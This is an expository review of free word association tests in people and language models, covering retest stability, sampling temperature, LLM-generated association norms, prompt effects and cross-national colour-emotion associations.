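# Free association stability as a measure of language model dispositions and character

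## Word association tests, and what repeating one on a language model means

A free association test gives a person a word, called the cue, and asks for the first word that comes to mind. People often answer *bread* with *butter*, while their answers to a cue like *theory* vary widely. Psychologists have used the test for almost a century and a half to map how words are connected in memory, to compare groups of people and, with less success, to study individuals. Researchers have started giving the same test to language models, the programs that write the text in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They hope to find dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to answer in a certain way. These may differ from one model to the next and may be connected to what people loosely call a model's character.

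Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what counts as a stable answer. A person giving the same answer twice, three months apart, is quite different from a model giving the same answer in 20 conversations on one afternoon. The human research is the best place to start, because psychologists ran into most of the difficulties first.

### From Galton to Small World of Words

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton first studied his own associations by walking along Pall Mall in London and looking at each object he passed until it brought a thought or two to mind. Some days later he repeated the walk. The variety of his thoughts amazed him at first, but then he noticed that many of them recurred. In *Psychometric Experiments*, published in July 1879, he measured this repetition.

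He wrote 75 words on small sheets of paper, slid a sheet partly under a book, leaned forward until he could read the word, and started a chronograph. Once about two ideas had come directly from the word, he stopped the clock and wrote them down. He went through the list four times at intervals of about a month, partly in England and partly abroad. This gave him 505 ideas, of which only 289 were different. Twenty-nine ideas came up on all four occasions and made up 116 of the 505 records, or 23%. Another 167 ideas came up only once.

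Galton also tried to date each association to a period of his life, and succeeded for 124 of them. The associations that recurred every time included 12 of the 48 from boyhood and youth, 10 of the 57 from later manhood, and none of the 19 recent ones. The counts are small, and Galton was both the experimenter and the only subject. He did not publish the word lists because he thought they revealed too much about him, and people have continued to believe that such short answers reveal a lot about the person giving them.

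The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung brought the word association test into the clinic. He gave patients cue words and took slow or odd answers as signs of emotionally charged memories. Jung was interested in the individual patient. Grace Kent and Aaron Rosanoff, who also worked with psychiatric patients, needed to know which answers were ordinary before they could call any abnormal. In 1910 they published a table showing how often people gave each response to 100 cue words. Psychologists call such a table association norms. The most frequent answer to a cue is the modal answer, and its share of all the answers is the modal share.

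Norms have since become very large. The Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus, which British researchers collected between 1968 and 1971, covers 8,400 cues with 100 responses each. The University of South Florida norms cover 5,019 cues with about 149 people per cue. The largest current project is Small World of Words, in which online volunteers see 14 to 18 cues and type the first three words each brings to mind. Its English norms cover more than 12,000 cues with 100 people per cue. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) added 22,026 participants' responses to 5,877 German cues, and the project now collects data in 20 languages.

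Norms of this size show that most free association answers are common ones, with a long tail of rare ones. More than half of the 85,227 different responses in the German data occurred only once, but together they made up less than 6% of everything people typed. In the English norms, 85% of first answers to *brewery* are *beer*.

### Stable groups, changeable people

In *A Comparison of Word Association Measures as Predictors of Recall*, Mackenzie (1969) gave 126 cues to 283 university students on two occasions. The data contain two findings about people that seem to contradict each other.

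As a group, these students gave nearly the same table of answers regardless of which of them were asked, or on which of the two days. For each cue, Mackenzie split the sample in half and correlated the two halves' tables. The average correlation over cues was .96, after a standard correction for the smaller size of the halves. The group's tables from the first and second occasions correlated at .94.

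On average, an individual student gave the same answer on both occasions to only 33% of the cues. Earlier experiments that Mackenzie reviewed had found about 50% after one to three weeks, 32% after ten weeks, and 28% in a third study.

The group table can stay the same while individuals change their answers, because it adds up hundreds of answers and the changes cancel out. If one student switches from *wave* to *blue* and another switches from *blue* to *wave*, the totals don't change. Group norms also can't show whether people have patterns of their own. If 60% of a group answers *blue*, it may be that 60% of the people would always say *blue* and the rest never would. Or everyone may have the same mix of answers and say *blue* six times out of ten. A survey that asks each person once gives the same table either way.

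Mackenzie saw that a retest can distinguish students who draw at random from the group's table of answers from students who always repeat their own. If every student draws from the table, the chance of giving a particular answer twice is that answer's probability squared, and the chance of repeating any answer at all is the sum of these squares. A student's second test should also match their own first test no more often than it matches a stranger's. When Mackenzie paired students at random, they agreed on about 14% of cues, almost exactly as the sum of squares predicts. Students agreed with their own earlier answers on 33% of cues, so they aren't interchangeable. But they are far from fixed, since these two figures put them at about 0.22 on a scale from 0 (everyone draws from the common table) to 1 (everyone always repeats their own answer).

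Even that may overstate their consistency a little. Some students may have remembered what they wrote the first time, and Mackenzie acknowledged that the extra consistency might come only from taking the test twice.

The average also hides large differences between cues. Students repeated their answer to *cheddar* 94% of the time, but random pairs of students agreed on it 92% of the time. Presumably nearly everyone said *cheese*, so repeating it reveals nothing about the individual student. With *frail*, students repeated themselves only 37% of the time, but random pairs agreed just 5% of the time, so the answers carry far more information about the individual despite being less repeatable. Selecting cues for repeatability alone would fill a test with cues like *cheddar*. The same problem arises with language models, and a later section describes a method for separating the associations a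 model shares with others from those that are its own.

Fitzpatrick, Playfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing the Reliability of Word Association Data*, gave 100 cues to 36 sixteen-year-olds twice, about three months apart. They chose cues from the English words ranked 1,001 to 3,000 by frequency, because the most common words tend to produce one dominant response that would mask differences between people. On average, the teenagers repeated 25.5 of their 100 answers, with individuals ranging from 8 to 54.

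Fitzpatrick and colleagues then scored each teenager for typicality, giving one point for every answer that matched the age group's most common answer. The average score was 23.9 on the first test and 23.8 on the second, and individual teenagers' scores correlated at .855 across the two. Teenagers who gave conventional answers the first time tended to do so again, even though about three quarters of the words had changed. The kind of link between cue and answer was also fairly stable. The number of synonyms a teenager gave correlated at .72 across the tests, and the number of looser links in meaning, such as *fence* followed by *field*, correlated at .82.

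I would not want to lean on 36 teenagers for the exact figures.

The sample of 36 is small, but the pattern makes sense because summing over 100 answers averages out the chance in each one, just as summing over 283 students does. A person's 100 answers together can therefore be a good measure of that person, even though any single answer is a poor one.

The most common (modal) answer to a cue also tends to stay the same over years, though the exact percentage of people giving it is less stable. In *Normes d'associations verbales pour 520 mots concrets*, Bonin, Méot and colleagues (2013) compared answers to 49 French cues with norms from 1998, in which those cues had produced especially strong modal answers. The modal answer was the same for 48 of the 49. Of 59 answers that had ranked third in 1998, 24 no longer appeared. The percentages of people giving the 48 unchanged modal answers correlated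 at only .62 between the two studies, though choosing only cues with strong modal answers narrows the range of percentages and so lowers the correlation.

Word association norms differ between age groups. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also tested people over 65, and compared each participant with norms from their own age group and from the other one. Participants matched about 25.6 modal answers from other people their own age, but only about 19.1 from the other age group. The data can't show whether people's associations change as they grow old or whether each generation keeps its own. Either way, comparing a model with "human norms" means comparing it with the particular group of people who supplied them.

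### How a language model draws an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are pieces of text, often whole short words. The scores are converted into probabilities, and the software picks a token at random according to them. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. So when someone asks a model for the first word that comes to mind, each possible answer has a definite probability, and the answer they see is one random draw.

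Temperature is a setting in the formula. If the score of token i is zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1, the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. A lower temperature increases the differences between scores, so likely tokens become even more likely. A higher temperature reduces those differences. For single-token answers, an easier but equivalent method is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, then divide each result by their total so that they add up to one. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one.

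In practice, the simple recipe for temperature may not give the exact distribution over answers. A long word may take several tokens, and temperature then acts at each step instead of on the whole word. Many services also cut off the least likely tokens before drawing. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so the probability of *blue* is an average over all the reasoning that might come before it. There is still a distribution over answers, but it depends on the settings as well as the model.

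The scores come from training, which starts with the model learning to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all later training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies; preference optimisation, which raises the probability of replies that judges prefer; and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that meet some goal. Character training is post-training meant to give a model particular traits, values and manner. Any of these stages can shift the probabilities behind a one-word answer, intentionally or not.

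Researchers have begun to collect word association norms from language models on a large scale. A table of these norms can look just like a human one, but a single model's table describes repeated answers from one respondent rather than answers from a population. In human norms, 0.6 beside *blue* means that 60 of 100 people said it. In norms from a single model, it means that the model said *blue* in 60 of 100 draws.

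Psychologists have long wanted a table of this second kind but could never quite get one. Mackenzie explained that someone who answers the same cue a hundred times remembers the earlier answers, and may repeat them for consistency or avoid them for variety. The answers are then no longer independent. Playfoot and Burysek, in *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials*, found that people's answers to one cue also influence their responses to later, different cues. If a model starts a new conversation for every question and has no memory feature switched on, an experimenter can give it the cue *sea* a thousand times without its earlier answers influencing later ones. Putting all the cues into one conversation loses this advantage, because the earlier answers become part of the text from which the model computes its next scores.

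### Three answers and one disposition

Suppose a model answers the cue *sea* with *blue*, *wave* or *salt*, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model and its settings stay the same, two independent draws will agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46).

Both answers are *blue* with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both are *wave* with probability 0.09, and both are *salt* with probability 0.01, so the two answers match with probability 0.46. Mackenzie used this sum of squares for interchangeable students, and it applies exactly here because both draws come from the same table. An experimenter who asks once on Monday and once on Friday is more likely than not to get different answers, even though the disposition hasn't changed and the difference is only sampling noise.

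Lowering the temperature to 0.5 means squaring the probabilities, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing these by their sum, 0.46. The new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two draws now agree 65% of the time.

| Temperature | *blue* | *wave* | *salt* | Chance that two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
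| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so an agreement rate means little unless one knows the temperature, and rates from studies that used different temperatures can't be compared directly. The last row is especially easy to misread, because near temperature zero a model that prefers *blue* by 34% to 33% repeats it as consistently as one that prefers it by 99% to 1%. Perfect repetition there shows which answer the model prefers, but not how strongly.

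Counting the answers over many draws gives an estimate of the disposition itself. With n independent draws, the standard error of an estimated probability p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.6 and 20 draws, that is about 0.11, so a 95% interval runs roughly from 0.4 to 0.8. If one batch of 20 has 12 *blue* answers and the next has nine, the difference is 0.15. The standard error of a difference between two such batches is also about 0.15, so this result gives no reason to think the disposition changed. A hundred draws bring the standard error on 0.6 down to about 0.05, the same precision that the English Small World of Words norms get from 100 people per cue.

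A single language model shows the same pattern as people, whose associations are stable across groups but change within individuals. Single draws from the model agree with each other less than half the time, while tables from large batches of draws agree almost perfectly. The same model could therefore be reported as "46% stable" or "99% stable", and both figures would be correct.

### Four kinds of repetition

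The simplest way to repeat a question is to ask it again within one run, starting a new conversation each time and keeping the model, wording, settings and day the same. This measures how concentrated the distribution of answers is. If 19 of 20 answers are *blue*, the model strongly prefers *blue* in that exact setting.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't be fairly compared with the human retest figures, so it doesn't show that models are more stable than people. Between tests, Fitzpatrick's teenagers lived through three months of school, moods, conversations and forgetting, and Galton did some of his trials in another country. The associations that recurred had lasted through those changes. A model's parameters stay the same from one draw to the next, so agreement within a run follows from the probabilities by arithmetic, as in the table above. High agreement in one run shows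 that the distribution is peaked, but not that it lasts.

Repeating the test at a later date is closer to a human retest only when the model may have changed in the meantime. If the experimenter runs the model on their own computer and changes nothing, a second run a month later just adds more samples from the same model. The date can matter when a company serves the model over the internet, because the company may have changed the model or its hidden instructions without changing its name. A retest is then partly a test of whether it is still the same model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists silent updates by providers among the common reasons why results fail to replicate, and asks researchers to record the provider, version, query date, temperature and exact prompt.

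Rewording the request is a harder test. One can ask for "the first word that comes to mind" or "a single word you associate with this one", or move the cue from the beginning of the request to the end. A person would treat these as the same question, but a model receives different text each time and computes different scores, so *blue* may not remain the top-scoring word. If it does, the preference doesn't depend on one exact wording. Psychologists call this kind of check parallel forms. For models, it is arguably the closest equivalent to the three months between a teenager's two tests, because it changes the circumstances without changing the respondent.

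The last kind compares one version of a model with its successor, which may have had different post-training or been trained from scratch. Agreement between versions would suggest that something in the maker's data or methods keeps producing the same disposition. Disagreement would not count against the stability of either version, because the two are different respondents.

An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. A model could answer *blue* in every draw of one run but switch to *wave* under a new wording, and next year's version could do the same. So it matters which kind of repetition a study used before calling an answer a stable default. A stable default is an answer that one model gives nearly every time although most other models answer differently. Answering *cheese* to *cheddar* would pass every test of repetition, but it wouldn't be a stable default because most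 models would give the same answer.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test measures whatever it measures. Formally, it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between respondents rather than error. Two estimates of it are the test-retest correlation and split-half reliability, which compares scores from two halves of the same data. Validity is whether the test measures what it is said to measure. One way to show validity is to predict some other behaviour from the test's scores.

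Low reliability limits how well a test can predict an outcome. If an observed score is a true score plus random error unrelated to the outcome, its correlation with the outcome equals the true score's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. The true score's correlation can be at most 1, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40) with a perfectly measured outcome. If the outcome has a reliability of only 0.70, this limit is also multiplied by the square root of 0.70 and falls to about 0.53.

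Suppose someone wants to link models' associations to their conduct. They score models on how gloomy their one-word answers are, using a handful of cues and one draw per cue, and find a weak correlation with how gloomy the models' stories are. The two may have little to do with each other, or the score may have been mostly sampling noise. More draws and more cues would make the score more reliable and so raise the highest correlation it could show, and both are easy to collect from models.

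A reliable score may still fail to predict other traits. If we treat the retest correlation of .855 as the reliability of Fitzpatrick and colleagues' typicality score, the score could in principle correlate as highly as .92 with some other trait, but the evidence from people on what associations predict is mixed. Group norms predict facts about words rather well. In Mackenzie's experiment, various measures of how strongly the words on a list were associated correlated at between .59 and .88 with how many of them students later recalled, though over only ten lists. Similarity scores computed from the English Small World of Words norms correlate at about .81 with people's direct judgments of how related two words are. For individuals, Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the findings on personality, psychosis and cognitive function as equivocal. They suspect that inconsistent methods are partly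 to blame, especially judging people against norms from some other population. They may be right, but better methods could also confirm that associations predict little about these traits.

A reliable but invalid test is, if anything, a greater danger with language models, because tests are so easy to repeat exactly. Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for results that look like psychological traits but come from the details of the test. In one case that Lin reviews, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 97.5% on questions about people's false beliefs. When the experimenters had an object placed *on* a box instead of *in* it, the score fell to zero. Repeating the test with the original wording would only have confirmed the first score. In another case, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

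Lin therefore asks for more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort documents needs to show that it sorts them accurately. A researcher who claims that a model has a trait needs to show that its scores are consistent over time and across equivalent wordings, and that they relate to other measures as the trait would predict. For free association, the last requirement would mean showing, across many models, that those with a certain pattern of answers also behave differently in other settings. Finding enough independent models is difficult. Mackenzie's 283 students had grown up separately, whereas models from one company may share training data and methods, and ten versions of one model supply less evidence than ten unrelated respondents would.

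## Word association norms collected from language models

In *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 12,282 English cues from the Small World of Words project 100 times to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. (7B and 8B are sizes, in billions of parameters.) They prompted the models for "the first 3 words you associate to it", as short as possible and with no other text, and included one example, the input *sea* with the output *water, beach, sun*.

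Abramski and colleagues cleaned the data, which included correcting spellings and merging plurals with singulars. This left 11,545 cues and more than three million answers from each model. They then turned each set of answers into a network. If a model answered *dog* with *cat* 20 times, they drew a link of weight 20 between the two words. They dropped words missing from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and every link of weight one, so an association counted only if it came from at least two people or two draws. Finally, they kept only the largest connected part of each network.

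| Source | Different answers | Links after filtering | Links shared with the human network | Correlation with reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 317,344 | | −.626 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 199,103 | 23% | −.615 |
| Llama | 105,367 | 546,866 | 13% | −.614 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 64,599 | 15% | −.662 |

The shared links are a percentage of all the links in either network, counting only words that appear in both.

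The last column comes from a test meant to validate the norms. People recognise *nurse* as a real word faster after seeing *doctor* than after seeing *doctrine*, an effect called semantic priming. Abramski and colleagues simulated this in each network by placing "activation" on the first word and letting it spread along the links, with more flowing along heavier ones. They tested 50 target words, each with one related and one unrelated first word. In all four networks the related word sent more activation to the target, and the more activation a target received, the faster people had recognised it.

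This is reasonable evidence that the models' answers are associations and not noise, but it hardly distinguishes one network from another. Haiku's network has a fifth as many links as the human one, yet predicts human reaction times slightly better. The word pairs were also easy. In all 50, listed in the preprint of *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024), the related word had speeded people up by at least two thirds of a standard deviation. A network can pass by linking *dill* more closely to *pickle* than to *cane*. Models do less well on harder comparisons. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, tried five word association tasks and found that prompted models did not match people on all of them.

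The preprint also includes an analysis of gender stereotypes, missing from the published paper, in which the models do differ. It tested whether words such as *woman* sent more activation than words such as *man* to 25 stereotypically female adjectives (*gentle*, *emotional*), and the reverse for 25 stereotypically male ones (*dominant*, *forceful*). For the female adjectives, the effect size was 0.69 in the human network, 0.67 in Haiku's, 0.32 in Mistral's and 0.15 in Llama's. For the male adjectives, Llama's network had the largest effect, 0.72, and Mistral's the smallest, 0.20. These could be differences in disposition, but nobody has checked whether they appear again in a second run or with a new prompt.

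Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) reused the norms in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* and found that people and all three models answered more abstract cues with words that have more masculine associations. Because this tendency is so general, it presumably comes from the language the models learned, and it can't be used to distinguish one model from another.

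### What 100 draws can stand for

Each model's 100 answers to a cue come from one respondent instead of 100, so filtering out links of weight one removes different things from the human and model networks. A human link of weight one may be an association that one person holds firmly and nobody else shares, while a model's is a response that the same model gives in about one draw in a hundred.

A model might still stand in for a population, since it learned from text by a great many people. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, running more than a million trials each on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In each trial, they told the model to be a particular participant from the human data, with that person's age, gender, education, dialect and location. The models' answers were still far less varied than people's. They measured the spread of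 answers to each cue by its entropy in bits, where losing one bit is like halving the number of equally common answers. GPT-4o's entropy was 2.86 bits below the human figure, and Llama's was 2.91 bits below. If people's answers to a cue were spread as widely as 22 equally common words, GPT-4o's would be spread as widely as about three.

Giving the model a profile of the participant may make its answers less varied. In *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms*, Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues ran Mistral on all the cues with and without such profiles. It gave 32,792 different answers with them and 43,993 without them, compared with 134,217 from people.

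One hundred responses sampled from a model estimate its distribution of associations under one prompt. They are a poor substitute for responses from 100 people, but this is not a problem when studying the model's own dispositions.

Xiao and colleagues tried reading the probabilities directly from the model, which would be simpler than drawing 100 times. But many of the most likely tokens were fragments such as *un* and *ther*, and they would have had to guess how to combine these into words. Repeated prompting avoids that problem and also works on models whose makers don't reveal probabilities.

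### Varying the temperature

Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used to collect their norms. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026, *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*) asked for it but could not get it, and their own trials suggested that it was not the usual setting of 1. They therefore used the same prompt to collect new associations from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. They used 490 of the cues, again with 100 repetitions, and analysed only the first of the three answers.

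They measure diversity by counting the different first answers to a cue. To measure typicality, they take the share of people who gave each answer and convert it to a number of standard deviations above or below the average share for that cue. Suppose 70% of people give one answer and three other answers get 10% each. The average share is 25% and the standard deviation is 26 points, so the popular answer scores about 1.7, each of the others −0.6, and a word that nobody gave −1.0. A model's typicality is the average score over its 100 draws. People's own answers to this cue would average about 1.0, so a model that always gave the popular answer would count as more typical than people are.

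| Respondent | Different answers per cue at temperature 0.3 | at 1 | at 2 | Typicality at 0.3 | at 1 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

People gave 38.4 different answers per cue, with an average typicality of 1.67. No model at any temperature reproduced that combination. Mistral came close to human diversity only at temperature 2, where its typicality had fallen to less than half the human figure. Temperature had almost no effect on Qwen's answers. Rodriguez and colleagues liken Qwen to a single prototypical person, but real people are less conventional than that. The teenagers in Fitzpatrick's study gave their age group's most common answer to only about 24 cues in 100.

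Results varied widely between cues, which the averages don't show. For *beach*, 47% of people said *sand*. Mistral gave the same answer in 49% of draws, Llama in 31% and Qwen in all 100 draws. For some other cues, each model's typicality was below zero, meaning its usual answers were ones few or no people gave.

How common or concrete a cue was affected the answers in much the same way for people and models. Rare to moderately common cues, about three quarters of the total, tended to draw answers more common than themselves, while very common cues tended to draw less common ones. Abstract cues drew more concrete answers, while concrete cues drew answers about as concrete as themselves. Temperature barely changed either pattern, even for Mistral, whose specific answers changed a great deal. Similarly, the teenagers replaced most of their words after three months but kept making the same kinds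 of link between cue and answer. People give fewer different answers to concrete cues than to abstract ones, but Abramski and colleagues found no such effect in Mistral's answers without profiles, so models may lack this regularity.

It is therefore risky to call an association stable after testing it at only one temperature. Llama at temperature 0.3 gave 1.5 different answers per cue and Qwen at temperature 1 gave 1.4, so they look about equally stable. At temperature 2, however, Llama gave 27.5 and Qwen gave 2.6. Repetition at a high temperature is evidence of a strong preference. For single-token answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities to its square root, so an answer that is 20 times as likely as its nearest rival at temperature 2 is 400 times as likely at temperature 1.

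Even then, a count of different answers is a crude guide, because a word drawn once adds as much as a word drawn 90 times. Five different answers could mean a modal share of 96% or 20%. Qwen's perfectly repeatable *sand*, like *cheese* for *cheddar*, is weak evidence about Qwen in particular, because people and Mistral also tend to give it.

The missing temperature also casts doubt on the variety figures in the original norms, where Llama gave two and a half times as many different answers as Mistral. In the new data, Llama gave fewer than Mistral at every temperature. The two studies aren't quite comparable, since the first counted all three answers and ran compressed copies of these models, but the reversal suggests that the settings account for much of the difference.

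### Do the associations match what happens inside the model?

A model's answers alone don't show whether an association reflects how the model represents words in general or only how it handles this task. This is hard to settle with people, but researchers can inspect the activations of an openly available model, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a word. If words that draw similar answers also have similar activations, especially in ordinary sentences unrelated to the test, then the answers reflect something more general than how the model responds to one prompt.

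Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, made this comparison for eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 5,000 common nouns and asked for five associations, in 126 separate runs per noun at temperature 0.7. They measured how similar two nouns were in behaviour by comparing the answers they drew, giving less weight to answers that were common across nouns. They measured how similar the nouns were inside the model by comparing the directions of their activations. They then correlated the two measures over 500,000 pairs of nouns.

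The average correlation was .18. It was slightly higher, at .20, for FastText, an older set of word vectors computed without any of these models, and much higher, at .74, for the activations of the other seven models. Schiekiera and colleagues explained 56.9% of the variation in a model's internal similarities for new words using FastText, a second older model and the other models' activations. Adding the model's own free associations raised this by 0.2 percentage points.

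The free association task partly explains the low correlation of .18. The correlation was .43 in a forced-choice version, where the models picked the two words most related to the cue from a list of 16. Across all the lists, each noun appeared with every other noun once. In free association, two nouns picked at random may have no answers in common, and then the data give almost no information about how similar they are to the model. So the low correlation doesn't show that a frequent answer is superficial. The method compares whole patterns of similarity between cues and doesn't test whether a particular link, such as *sea* to *blue*, has a counterpart inside the model.

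The correlation for free association was also higher when the activations came from the task prompts themselves (.20) than when they were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word (.14). Some of the small agreement therefore depends on the test instructions being in the prompt.

Free associations do differ enough between models to help identify them. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced the data, given only how similar one cue's answers were to those for 1,000 other cues. On cues it had not seen in training, it was right 58.7% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. With forced-choice data, it was right 99.96% of the time. Part of the difference between models' free associations may be in how varied their answers are rather than which words they prefer.

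Their counts of different answers also complicate Rodriguez and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen's answers are uniform because of its size. Under identical prompts and settings, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave 14.4 different associations per cue, the fewest of the eight models, and the 8-billion-parameter rnj-1 gave 31.9, the most. Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, was more varied than Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. Within this range, at least, something other than size determines how much a model repeats itself. Differences in training are a likely explanation.

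### Emotional words in Slovenian

Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, studied the content of associations rather than their variety. They picked the 20 cues in the Slovenian Small World of Words with the most positive emotional ratings, such as *freedom* and *mom*, and the 20 with the most negative, such as *death* and *violence*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, a model with extra training on Slovene, to name three things each word reminded them of.

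They then scored the answers for valence, from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). After negative cues, all three models gave more negative answers on average (0.29 for Llama and Claude, 0.25 for GaMS) than people did (0.37). After positive cues, Llama and Claude (both 0.78) gave more positive answers than people (0.73), but GaMS (0.71) did not. People often answer a word with its antonym, which pulls their average towards the middle. The models almost never did, and Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is why their answers were generally more extreme.

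The models' answers were also more predictable than people's, mostly synonyms of the cue or closely related words. Human answers to *resnica* (truth) included the rhyme *ni plenica* (no diaper), and someone responded to *death* by asking why bananas are yellow. The models gave fewer odd answers, and those were less strange, such as Claude's invented word for "non-victory" in response to *defeat*.

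The difference in originality is probably real, given how much more varied people's answers were in the large English data, but this comparison exaggerates it. Each model gave three answers to each of 40 cues, or 120 in total, while the Slovenian norms contain about 60 answers per cue, or about 2,400 for the same cues. A larger sample will contain more unusual answers regardless of who produced it. The valence averages don't have this problem, although Vintar and Javoršek say that 40 cues are too few to generalise from. They also remark that the models seemed to show distinct and consistent personal traits, but with only one set of answers per model, they couldn't check whether a second set would show the same traits.

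### How much of the answer comes from the prompt?

Norms like these may partly measure the prompt. The prompt in the English study includes the example *sea: water, beach, sun*, in which all three answers are short, concrete nouns from the same scene. It also includes an instruction to keep answers as short as possible. Because everything in the prompt affects the model's response probabilities, the example might favour answers of its own kind over opposites, adjectives or verbs for all 12,000 cues.

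Some contamination is obvious. Mistral took *input*, *output* and *association* from the instructions and gave them as answers far more often than people did, even to cues like *flower* and *monkey*. Abramski and colleagues left these words in the data because *input* is a good answer to *feedback*, and no filter can reliably separate valid answers from contaminated ones. A contaminated answer could recur in every run without reflecting what the model associates with the cue.

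The earlier Mistral experiment is the best evidence on subtler effects because it changed the prompt while keeping the model and cues the same. The networks from the prompts with and without participant profiles shared only 30% of their links. However, Abramski and colleagues counted a link that appeared once the same as one that appeared 90 times, and two runs of an identical prompt would also differ in many of their rare links. Without a figure for the overlap between two such runs, nobody can tell how much of the 70% difference is due to the profiles and how much is sampling noise.

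The studies also disagree about what kind of associations models make, and the prompt may be one reason. In the Mistral experiment, people tended to answer *man* and *woman* with words of the same type, such as *woman*, *male* and *girl*, while the model tended to give things that go with them, such as *suit* and *makeup*. Vintar and Javoršek, whose prompt had no example, found the reverse, with models giving mainly synonyms and people giving a wider range of associations. But the two studies also used different models, languages and cues, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of including an example.

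Some evidence also counts against the objection. Rodriguez and colleagues kept the *sea* example in their prompt. For the cue *beach*, copying from it would have produced *sea*, *water* or *sun*, all sensible answers. Qwen gave *sand* every time, and Mistral gave it about as often as people do. That is only one cue, but it shows that a closely related example doesn't always determine the answer. The scarcity of opposites also isn't limited to prompts with examples, since it appeared in Slovenian without one.

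The objection applies most to similarities between models, because if three models all avoid opposites after reading the same example, the example may be the cause. It applies less to differences between models that read identical prompts, such as the gender effects in Llama and Haiku, although models may also differ in how closely they imitate an example.

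## Colour associations and favourite colours in people

Free answers are hard to compare between groups, because two groups may give few of the same words. Colour surveys avoid this problem by giving everyone the same short lists to choose from. Galton believed that quick, trivial answers to his word lists revealed a lot about the person who gave them, and some people believe the same of answers about colours. Psychologists have tested this belief directly for favourite colours.

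### Thirty nations and twelve colour words

Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations*, asked 4,598 people from 30 nations which emotions they connect with colours. Participants took the survey online in one of 22 languages. They saw 12 colour words one at a time, in random order: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, turquoise, purple, pink, brown, black, grey and white. Each word appeared above a wheel of 20 emotions, such as joy, guilt and disgust, with five circles per emotion for rating its intensity. Participants could choose any number of emotions, including none, and chose about three per colour on average.

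Tham, Sowden and colleagues (2019) point out in *A systematic investigation of conceptual colour associations* that people agree more when they pick from a list than when they associate freely in their own words. In one earlier study with a fixed list, every American participant matched *stop* with red. In another, Mexican students who could add their own answers gave 399 concepts for 16 colours, and an association counted as well established if just 20% of them gave it. People from different nations would probably agree less on the emotion question if they could answer it in their own words.

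With 12 colours and 20 emotions, each nation has a table of 240 probabilities. The entry for red and love is roughly the share of that nation's participants who chose love for red, at any intensity. Averaged over the 30 nations, these links reached 40%:

| Colour | Emotions |
|---|---|
| Black | sadness, fear, hate |
| Red | love, anger |
| Pink | love, joy, pleasure |
| Grey | sadness, disappointment |
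| Yellow | joy |
| Orange | joy, amusement |
| White | relief |

Blue had no link that strong, even though English speakers talk about feeling blue. Nor did green, turquoise, purple or brown.

Jonauskaite and colleagues measured how closely each nation followed the common pattern by correlating its 240 probabilities with the average of the other 29 nations. Leaving the nation out of the average avoids comparing it partly with itself. That made almost no difference with 30 nations, but it would matter with five. The correlations averaged .88 and ranged from .68 for Egypt to .94 for Spain. Correlations between pairs of nations averaged .78 and ranged from .50 for the Netherlands and Azerbaijan to .95 for France and Switzerland, whose participants all answered in French.

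The averages of .88 and .78 are really the same finding. Suppose each nation's table is a common pattern plus departures of its own, unrelated to anyone else's. If two nations then correlate at .781, one nation should correlate with the average of 29 others at

.781 / √((1 + 28 × .781) / 29) ≈ .88.

The second correlation is higher only because averaging cancels most of the other nations' departures from the common pattern. Under this simple model, about 78% of the variation within a nation's table is common to all nations. The other 22% is a mix of national differences and sampling noise. The noise is not negligible, because the smallest national sample had 69 people, and a probability of 16% estimated from that many people has a standard error of about four percentage points.

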